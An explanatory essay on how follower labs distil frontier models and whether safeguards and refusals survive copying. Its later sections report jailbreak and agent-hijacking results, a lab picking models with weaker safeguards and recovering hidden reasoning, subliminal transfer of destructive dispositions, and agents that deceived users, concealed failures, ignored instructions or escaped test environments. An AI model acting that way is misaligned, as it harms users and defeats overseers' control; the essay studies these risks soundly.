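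The argument that every developer trains on other companies' models is partly true. According to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia, the American company Thinking Machines, which makes Inkling, used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start its fine-tuning. Sequoia notes that this was legal because Moonshot publishes its model for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors.

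### What a small model can learn from a teacher

Copying looked less useful in 2023, when Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. The imitations learned ChatGPT's confident style, and human raters thought they were about as good as ChatGPT. But they hardly improved on tests of factual knowledge, coding and mathematics, except on tasks that the copied answers covered well.

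Copiers now have better material than the short, finished answers they collected in 2023. A reasoning model writes out thousands of words of working, including its false starts and corrections, and a student model can learn from all of it. Student models also start out stronger.

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, ran a fairly clean test of how much a model gains from training on another model's answers. They started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B before any post-training. For training data, they had DeepSeek-R1 write one solution to each of the 920 problems set between 1983 and 2023 in the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. They kept the solutions with wrong answers, which were about 15% of the total. After five passes through the data, Qwen's score on the 30 problems of the 2024 competition, averaged over 32 attempts, rose from 16.8%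 to 61.2%.

They compared it with three models that other teams had made from the same starting point by reinforcement learning, with no teacher.

| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B before post-training | none | 16.8% | 8.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, SimpleRL | 8,000 | 27.3% | 10.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, ORZ | 57,000 | 41.9% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, DAPO | 17,000 | 50.6% | 32.9% |
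| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 920 | 61.2% | 50.0% |

Reinforcement learning often needs more than 16 attempts at each problem, so one pass through DAPO's 17,000 problems means generating at least 272,000 solutions. The distilled model needed 920 solutions. This comparison leaves out the cost of building R1, which a copier avoids.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the student had learned only R1's style. It wrote "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively" far more often than the models trained without a teacher. When they blocked it from using such words, its score fell but stayed comparable, so the improvement didn't come from style alone. The 920 solutions can't contain much mathematics, so they probably taught the model to use knowledge it already had from pretraining, by trying several approaches and checking its work.

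DeepSeek's own comparison gave a similar result. The same Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning and 72.6% after distillation from R1, according to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The distillation used about 800,000 examples. Hindustan Times, citing a study published in July 2026, reports that a smaller DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

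More examples help most when the student model is small or the problems are hard. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared Qwen models distilled on about 1,000 carefully chosen examples with Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled on its large set. On AIME problems, the models trained on fewer examples scored 10% against 37% at 7 billion parameters, and 37% against 83% at 32 billion. On a test of graduate-level science questions, both 32-billion-parameter models scored 60%. The models did not all start from the same version of Qwen, so the amount of data may not explain the whole difference.

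Distillation can also lower a student model's scores. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found this on a few logic tasks, and using a stronger teacher did not reliably fix it.

In most of these experiments the teacher was a DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek publishes R1's weights. The experiments show that distillation works well, but not that Chinese developers need American teachers for it. The students were also small. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly ninety times as many as the largest student.

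### Why a frontier model gains less

DeepSeek's results also suggest that large models can learn without a teacher. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its 671-billion-parameter V3, with no worked solutions to start from, the model reached 71.0% on AIME 2024. The much smaller Qwen model scored only slightly higher with R1's help.

Reinforcement learning is also a step that copying can't fully replace. The model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's answers, and generating those attempts is most of the cost. American companies now use more than half their computing for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. Lambert argues that distillation mattered more before this change. A follower now uses a leader's answers to get its model started, particularly in a field where the leader is far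 ahead, but still has much more work to do. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Followers might do nearly as well with open-weight teachers, which would weaken the case that they depend on Claude and GPT.

Beren (2026) similarly argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that training on a frontier model's answers is an efficient way to get a model reasoning, but that Chinese progress would not slow much if this training stopped.

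Anthropic's September allegations suggest one gap in this argument. Claude can't make the student model's attempts for it, but it can help with nearly everything else in the training process. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help develop the environments in which its models practise, and that Zhipu had it write training tasks, solutions and tests. Lambert himself says that finding good prompts is often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning set today. Such help might save a follower months of work even if its model never imitates Claude's answers, though no experiment has measured how much it helps.

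### How much of the lag copying explains

Hindustan Times puts Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones, and quotes an estimate by Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, that the gap could almost double without distillation. This is one expert's judgement, not a measurement. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind if the gap depended on computing power alone. If Khan is right, distillation accounts for most of the difference between that gap and the actual one, which leaves little to be explained by published research, engineering or anything else that helps a follower make up for having fewer chips.

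An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, want the American government to impose sanctions over distillation but concede that the amount of capability it transfers is unclear and disputed.

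The timing also makes it harder to credit the large campaigns of 2026 with the catching up. SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch AI's index put the best Chinese model about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025 and 9 points behind that November. By mid-2026 the gap was about 5 points. Most of the narrowing therefore came before the campaigns that Anthropic counted, and the gap widened during 2025, when the agencies say several of the campaigns were under way. Copying may still have been important, because Chinese developers may well have trained on GPT-4's answers before anyone was counting.

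Talent partly explains how Chinese labs keep up. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, by one count of papers at the field's main conference. Many of them work in America, though, and Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* notes that the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay there. Epoch also doubts that followers make up for fewer chips by inventing better methods faster, because many of the most notable innovations came from the companies with the most computing power. But followers can copy methods without using any of the answers a leader's model gives. Even Anthropic says Chinese labs have world-class talent and are held back by a shortage of computing power.

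In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told the company's AI research team that it would not rely on distillation even if it temporarily fell behind, according to TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says ByteDance's Seed team won't rely on AI distillation* (2026). TechNode adds that this was not reported as a companywide ban on every form of distillation. Zhang said ByteDance should give up short-term gains for long-term ones, according to The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation*. Two employees gave another motive, according to Shopifreaks' *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming rules out distillation on its AI models* (2026). They said that ByteDance still runs TikTok's business outside China, and that training on American models would bring more scrutiny from Washington.

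ByteDance's language models trail Alibaba's, and Shopifreaks, relaying The Information, attributes this to ByteDance's restraint in using distillation. If so, a rich company with plenty of engineers fell behind because it copied less, which would support Khan. But the models available in early August had finished or nearly finished training before Zhang's speech, so the explanation works only if ByteDance was already avoiding distillation. It might also have trailed for other reasons.

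Anthropic claims that new countermeasures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, Hindustan Times reports. This will allow a better test of Khan's view. If Khan is right, the lag should grow as followers release models trained after the change. Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at its release in November than Kimi K3 was at its own, but Moonshot may have collected the data for it before the countermeasures. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts only a temporary setback, worst for independent start-ups and milder for large technology companies, which have their own data.

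### Whether a copier can pass the leader

Some experts compare China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. Zhang Yiming reportedly told his staff that distillation would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but rarely get ahead.

The way distillation works partly supports them, since a student that imitates its teacher perfectly only matches it. In the AIME experiments, the students scored lower than their teacher, R1, which got 79.8% against 72.6% for the best 32-billion-parameter student.

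A follower can also go beyond imitation by discarding the teacher's wrong answers, learning from several teachers with different strengths, or doing its own reinforcement learning. The Chinese company Skywork trained DeepSeek's 72.6% student further and raised its score to 79.7%, level with a teacher about twenty times its size. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which was at one point better than the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. Followers could therefore pass a leader, at least for a while, but the extra training takes computing power, which Chinese followers are short of.

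A follower's model becomes a misuse risk once it is useful to an attacker, even if it still trails the leader's. In its September report, Anthropic claims that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. It gives no figures, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 is some evidence against the claim. American officials accuse Moonshot of distilling on a large scale, and Kimi K3 came close to the leaders on general tests but was far behind them at hacking. According to Anthropic, Zhipu targeted hacking ability directly before releasing GLM-5.3, building hacking challenges from public lists of software flaws and collecting another American lab's solutions to them. GLM-5.3 then became the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber ability, though it still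 trailed the leaders. Two models aren't conclusive, but they suggest that a follower gains a dangerous skill mainly by training for it.

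## Which safeguards survive copying

A follower that copied a leader's skill at hacking would be less worrying if it also copied the leader's refusal to help criminals. Anthropic says the safeguards against misusing Claude "do not transfer" when an unauthorized lab distils it. The Frontier Model Forum is a little more cautious, saying that copied models learn "little, if any" of their sources' safety training. Neither gives a measurement. The claim hardly needs one for system-level safeguards, which sit outside the model. Refusals are part of the model, and researchers have run several experiments on what happens to them, nearly all with small open-weight models.

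### Safeguards on the leader's computers

A copier doesn't get a leader's classifiers and account checks by collecting the model's answers, because these safeguards run outside the model. The copier could try to imitate a classifier by recording which requests it blocks, but that would mean sending thousands of plainly dangerous requests. Building a classifier from scratch would probably be easier.

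Leaders may come to rely more heavily on controlling who can use their models. Anthropic describes researchers who used Claude to study and redesign toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or poisons. Its biological classifier let most of this through because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably tell what a user intends in such cases, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. A company can run such a programme only while it controls who has access. If other leaders do the same, less of their protection will be in the model's behaviour, which a copier might partly reproduce.

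### Whether refusals come across

Refusals are text, so a developer copying a leader's model can collect them, but only by making requests that the model refuses. The campaigns Anthropic describes mostly asked for help with software and multi-step tasks. If Claude refused one in 10,000 of these requests, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would include about 15,000 refusals, and a copier that kept only successful solutions would discard them.

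In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained small models on data of roughly this kind. The data consisted of correct answers by Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to science and knowledge questions, with no harmful requests or refusals. Qwen3-32B complied with 4.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The students did not acquire this stricter standard. After training on its answers, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 21% and IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite with 9%. Both students had received refusal training from their own developers, which probably explains most of their refusals.

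Copying refusals on purpose can also fail. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 28,190 unsafe prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three small models on its answers, most of which were refusals. On 3,150 test prompts from another collection, MultiJail, o1-mini gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time. All three small models gave unsafe answers more often than before the training, though repeated runs showed that the Llama model's small rise could be chance.

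Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, studied how distillation affects a student model's existing refusals. They distilled larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen models into smaller ones of the same family, using about 15,000 harmless instructions.

| Student | Training data | Test | Harmful requests that succeeded, before | After |
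|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | o1-mini's answers to unsafe prompts | MultiJail | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | o1-mini's answers to unsafe prompts | MultiJail | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | o1-mini's answers to unsafe prompts | MultiJail | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmless instructions | HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Harmless instructions | HarmBench | 11.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmless instructions | HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% |

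Zhang and colleagues suspect that o1-mini's subtler answers caused much of the damage. About a third of its answers were careful, borderline discussions instead of flat refusals, and a small model may learn from them that the subject is acceptable. Removing these answers reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it. The researchers also think that heavy training on one narrow task overwrote earlier learning, which is consistent with the 5 to 8 point drop in the student models' scores on school mathematics problems.

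The table's figures from the Budathoki experiments come from training data in the chat format, which uses special markers to separate the user's message from the model's reply. With plain text, the Llama student's rate rose to 29.8% and the Gemma student's to 14.3%, while the Qwen student's barely changed. The researchers also trained the same students on the same instructions without a teacher. In the chat format, the Qwen student became just as unsafe as it had with a teacher, and the other two also became less safe, but by a smaller amount. Part of the erosion therefore comes from further training itself, whether or not the developer is copying another model.

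Existing open models also became less safe when DeepSeek distilled R1 into them by training them on its reasoning. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found the distilled model less safe than the original in every safety test. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found six distilled models 2.17% less accurate than their originals at identifying risky content. After additional safety training, the distilled models scored higher than the originals.

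Tang and Yen also made their students safer by showing them pairs of answers and training them to prefer the safer one. This cut compliance with HarmBench's harmful requests from 21% to 7% for the Qwen student and from 9% to 0.5% for the Granite student. Fine-tuning on example answers from a safety dataset instead raised both students' compliance to 60% or more. Students can also become safer without copying a teacher's excessive refusals, as they did in *SafeSteer* (2026), where the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions.

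A follower that trains its model on a leader's answers should therefore expect the model to pick up few of the leader's refusals, and the model may lose some of its own. But developers know how to restore refusals, at least in small models, so a follower that releases a model without them can't blame distillation alone.

### Why reasoning reaches dangerous subjects

Nearly all the exchanges that a copier collects show a model reasoning, and very few show it refusing. The AIME experiment suggested that worked solutions mainly teach a student model to use what it already knows from pretraining, which includes a great deal of chemistry, biology and software. A model that learns habits such as checking for mistakes from one subject can apply them to others, including dangerous ones.

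*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* gives some support for this. It found that the R1 models, with their stronger reasoning, gave more help with malicious requests than comparable models that don't reason at length.

Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can pass on biological and hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about them. It says it also found that significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work took fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. Its account is a few sentences long and gives no method, scores or model names, so outsiders can't check the findings or tell how large the effect is.

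Kimi K3's weakness at hacking suggests a limit to what reasoning can do. Better reasoning helps a model use what it knows, but a long attack on a network also requires knowledge and practice with tools, which the student may lack. Reasoning probably carries over best to questions a model can answer by thinking, and less well to tasks that require practice.

### Traits that pass without appearing in the data

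The experiments on refusals assume that a student learns what its training data show. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

Researchers created a teacher model by giving an existing model a trait, such as a love of owls. The teacher then wrote number sequences, computer code or solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on what remained. The copy trained on the owl-loving teacher's number sequences came to prefer owls too, VentureBeat reports. Copies trained on number sequences from a teacher with harmful tendencies called for crime and violence. Other AI models failed to find the traits when asked to look for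 them in the data.

The effect depended on teacher and student sharing a base model, meaning that both started from the same trained weights. Traits did not pass from a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to a student based on Qwen2.5. The researchers' explanation is that imitation pulls the student's weights towards the teacher's, and a short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that both models began with the same weights and that learning the trait moved the teacher's by a small amount Δ. On any input x, the two models' outputs then differ by roughly J(x)Δ, where J(x) records how strongly each weight affects the output. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

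s = η J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change gives

Δ · s = η |J(x)Δ|²

which is never negative. The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, even if x is only a list of numbers. This holds for small changes, and it doesn't guarantee that any particular trait comes along. If the student started from different weights, Δ describes a change to some other network and the argument no longer applies.

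As far as outsiders know, Kimi and Claude don't share a base model, so subliminal learning in its original form should not carry Claude's traits into Kimi. Subliminal learning matters more when a company distils its own models, or when a follower starts from someone else's open weights and trains on answers from a related model. Cloud told VentureBeat that using teachers and students from different families was a simple way to avoid the problem.

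A model can inherit weakened refusals from a teacher by training on its answers to harmless prompts. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened a teacher's refusals by varying amounts, then trained a copy of the original model on the teacher's answers to such prompts. At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher answered 92 of 100 harmful requests unsafely and its student answered 60 unsafely, compared with 6 for a student of the unaltered teacher. The effect was smaller in Llama-2, where a teacher that answered 45 requests unsafely produced a student that did so for only 5, but a teacher that answered 97 unsafely produced a student that did so for 33.

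In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied models' actions rather than their answers. They trained a Llama model to delete files and accounts when it could have archived or suspended them. This teacher model then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as producing reports, and the researchers discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or similar actions. They trained student models on the rest and gave them 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

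The students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. Some of this increase came from the terse style of the plans, which taught students to act at once. A control student, whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions, chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials. In a second test, the agents could investigate before acting, and their actions took effect. The students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of attempts, compared with 11.2% for the control student and 6.4% for the untrained model. Students still mostly obeyed when a task explicitly forbade deletion.

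The three training runs behind the 35.5% average varied widely, giving 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Dang and colleagues also found weak transfer from Llama to a Qwen model, which has a different base. The three Qwen runs averaged 25.5%, against 16.2% for untrained Qwen, but one scored well below the untrained model.

Tang and Yen have better evidence that a disposition can cross between model families. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one inclined to accept a risk of harm to people when that served its objective and one inclined to avoid it. Both versions wrote correct answers to the same science questions. In tests where an agent had to choose between its objective and someone's safety, Granite students of the cautious teacher avoided harm in 52% of cases, compared with 28% for students of the reckless one. For Qwen2.5 students, the figures were 59% and 31%. The cautious teacher's students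 were more careful than before training, so caution can transfer as well as recklessness. They also held back more often when only property was at risk.

The signal was partly in the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. Leaving these tokens out of the training cut the gap between the Granite students from 23 points to 10, and the gap between the Qwen students from 28 to 20. The signal remained after another model rewrote the answers, and after later safety training. But the effect was much weaker when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, and the Granite students then hardly differed. The experiment also does not show that refusals pass this way, because the two teachers refused harmful requests at about the same rate.

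Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, are more sceptical. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by keeping a model's original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. They found that animal preferences passed through number sequences only when this addition was neither too small nor too large, and that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the instructions the model saw. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, and in 13% without it.

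König, Dang, and Tang and Yen all trained small additions of this kind, so their results may not hold for a company that adjusts all the weights of a flagship model. Nief and colleagues studied how preferences pass through numbers, not how dispositions pass through ordinary answers. They also couldn't examine Cloud's experiments on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. A follower might unintentionally absorb a little of Claude's caution, or some of its faults, but nobody has shown this at the scale of Kimi or Qwen's largest models, so it would be unwise to count on it as a safeguard.

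### How leaders' safeguards limit what followers can take

Safeguards can also stop a follower from collecting the answers it wants. Anthropic says this happened when Zhipu tried to improve its GLM-5.3 model's hacking skill during development. Zhipu's researchers first tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, which has stricter safeguards against cyber misuse than earlier Claude models. They gave up on Fable because of those safeguards. According to Anthropic, Zhipu employees then chose the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model expressly because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. They used Opus 4.6 mostly to grade the other model's solutions to hacking problems.

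This is Anthropic's own account, and it favors Anthropic's newest product at the expense of an unnamed competitor. But it makes sense, because a classifier that blocks an answer blocks it for criminals and copiers alike. Refusals work the same way, since a copier can't learn how to solve a problem from a model that declines to solve it. Safeguards built to prevent misuse therefore also protect the leader's capability, but only in the subjects they cover. Fable's cyber safeguards, for example, would do little to stop someone from collecting its answers to ordinary programming questions.

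Suppose three leaders' models could all solve the hacking problems a follower wants to learn from, and their safeguards let through 1%, 10% and 60% of such requests. To get 10,000 solutions, the follower would have to send a million requests to the best-protected model but only about 17,000 to the least protected one. It will choose the least protected model, so it loses nothing if the best-protected leader tightens its safeguards to let through only 0.1%. What followers can take therefore depends on the least protected leader, and protection against determined criminals is limited in the same way because they can turn to the least careful developer.

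The least protected model a follower can copy may be one of the leader's own. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 four months before Fable 5 and kept selling it, so Fable's safeguards drove Zhipu partly to another Anthropic product. Anthropic saw the same shift to less protected models among users it suspects of dangerous biology. One researcher working on bird flu used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones block such research. Anthropic counts this as a partial success, since the weaker models gave little help. Diverting a follower to an older model is less satisfactory for the leader when that model is still good enough to train the follower's.

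Leading labs also have safeguards against copying, such as hiding a model's full reasoning. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek nevertheless recovered it from Opus models. Another lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique. Nearly all failed, but the lab used the few that worked to run a larger campaign. Anthropic has since changed how Claude handles earlier messages in a conversation to make such extraction harder.

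It is hard to know how much Fable's safeguards hindered Zhipu. GLM-5.3 still led the open-weight models on Epoch's cyber index, though it might have come closer to the best closed models if it had learned from Fable's solutions. Now that Zhipu has published GLM-5.3's weights, other developers can run it on their own computers and use it to teach their models the same skills. They can read its full output probabilities, which no leading lab would show them, and no classifier or account check would block them.

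## How safe the followers' own models are

A follower whose model inherits none of a leader's refusals can still train it to refuse harmful requests. Outsiders can partly check whether followers do this, because anyone can download an open-weight model and send it harmful requests. Government testers and security companies have focused on Chinese models and on hacking, so there is much less evidence about other followers and other dangers.

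### Refusing harmful requests

In September 2025, CAISI, the American testing body, got the most lopsided result. When its testers made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's refusal training, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also about 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on, an attack known as agent hijacking. The American models were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

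Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did much better ten months later, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI sent it 30 hacking requests with a plainly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded. When CAISI used a program to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. Hijacking harms the developer's own customers, so a follower has a commercial reason to prevent it.

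GLM-5.2 did less well on biology. It answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the models complied and how detailed their answers were, but not whether the answers were correct.

GLM-5.2 also never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). These tasks did not state a malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either, in the joint British and American test that NIST published. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the refusals hardly hindered testing. The security company Irregular, which also tests models for OpenAI, had GLM-5.3 attempt a series of simulated attacks in autumn 2026 and recorded no refusals, according to The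 Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Leaders' models, like followers' models, will help build exploits when no classifier blocks them. To measure hacking ability, CAISI switched off the classifiers around Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but left their refusal training in place. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 exploit-building tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%, against 21% for GLM-5.2. The leaders' refusal training evidently lets a lot of exploit work through, probably because legitimate security researchers do the same work. The classifiers are the main barrier for an ordinary customer of a leading lab.

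Although Kimi K3 didn't refuse, it usually failed. It completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one attempt out of ten and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models got past step 28. But followers' abilities are growing quickly. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Zhipu gave GLM-5.3 a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench in August 2026, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Zhipu's score for GLM-5.3 is more than double what CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2 a month earlier, although Zhipu may have run the test differently.

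Some evidence suggests that followers' models can be as safe as those of frontier labs. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* covers a test by Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance services, in which one Chinese model matched or beat Claude and GPT on safety. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models and found similar risks in both groups, according to the newsletter Import AI. The laboratory also found that models trained to reason at length were more capable and less safe, wherever they came from.

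### Agents that break their instructions

Followers' models can also misbehave without being misused. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after its testers told it not to. The Straits Times reports that Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived users, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions.

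The leaders' record is no better here. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in the summer of 2026 that their models had got past security controls and attacked other organisations' websites. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3 broke out of one of AISI's testing environments but did not try to attack other companies' sites.

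Followers may have had fewer serious incidents because their models are weaker, or they may have disclosed fewer. For *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, searched Chinese labs' technical papers for disclosures of such incidents. Colville found accounts of agents exploiting network access they already had and sometimes crashing internal systems, but none of agents escaping a properly secured environment. Chinese companies have to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. American federal law doesn't require public disclosure either, so OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed theirs largely by choice.

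### What followers publish

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of those results were available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis did not count general statements, such as DeepSeek's claim that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks.

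The 3.6% probably makes the companies look worse than they are. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not count a flagship model's test results toward its other sizes and versions, and that it warned that a missing result doesn't prove there was no test. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. A more telling finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control.

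The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a comparison across countries. The Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence the Institute collected up to June 3, 2026. The overall score is an average on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3. In the table, "current harms" is the experts' grade for a company's record of incidents and its models' results on safety benchmarks. The last column counts how many of four dangers the company published tests for: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, and scheming by the model.

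| Company | Model | Overall score | Current harms | Published safety framework | Dangers tested, of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.66 | B− | Yes | 4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 2.28 | C | Yes | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.01 | C | Yes | 4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 1.32 | D− | Yes | 4 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5 | 0.88 | C− | No | 0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Max | 0.87 | C− | No | 0 |
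| xAI | Grok 4.1 | 0.65 | F | Yes | 3 |
| DeepSeek | V4 | 0.47 | D− | No | 0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | 0.33 | F | No | 0 |

(Zhipu did publish a hacking score for GLM-5, but as a measure of ability.)

A safety framework is a company's published account of which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Meta's testing is close to the leaders'. Before releasing Muse Spark, it tested both the finished model and a version that doesn't refuse requests. Meta rated the risk from biological and chemical misuse as high without safeguards, and as moderate or lower with them. These are Meta's own ratings, but outsiders can at least read the evidence. xAI, Elon Musk's company, also has a framework, but it doesn't link crossing a danger threshold to a decision about release. Mistral has no framework and came last, although it is based in the European Union, which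 regulates AI more strictly than most places.

Zhipu and Alibaba scored better than Meta on current harms and not far behind OpenAI and Google. Alibaba's benchmark results were stronger than the reviewers had expected. Some followers' models therefore behave better than their developers' documentation would suggest.

The Institute relied mainly on public information, and it concedes that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return its survey. The experts chose their own weightings, and some indicators, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, are weak evidence of how safe its current models are. Moonshot, whose Kimi models lead the open-weight field, was not among the nine companies assessed.

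The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index* reported promising signs that the followers might narrow the gap. Meta then improved, but the grades of Zhipu, xAI and DeepSeek fell.

Followers have been more willing to make promises. Singer (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment in January, described a surprising consensus on safety among leading American and Chinese developers. The four companies without frameworks received some credit for signing safety commitments, but one reviewer dismissed the commitments as generic.

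Companies rarely disclose what they spend on safety, so outsiders can't compare their spending. About the closest comparison available publicly is of their safety teams. The reviewers gave Zhipu and Alibaba some credit for having dedicated teams and found no evidence of a meaningful one at xAI.

### What Chinese rules require

China regulates AI companies heavily, but its rules mostly concern content and the effects on users. According to the Institute's summary, the binding rules cover security assessments before deployment, algorithm filings, labels on generated content, and which requests a model must refuse. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of its turnover, and can lose its licence.

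No binding national rule explicitly addresses the risks of frontier models, such as help with biological weapons. Shenzhen requires companies to assess high-risk applications in advance, but it doesn't specify which risks, and Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek are based elsewhere. A draft standard from Shanghai lists malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication as dangers, but the evaluation it requires covers only cyberattacks.

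The national AI Safety Governance Framework goes further, but it is only guidance. Its second version called for attention to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile knowledge. According to Arab 48, the latest version, from September 2026, warns that models may gain access without permission, deceive evaluators and hide their abilities. SemiAnalysis notes that it imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities.

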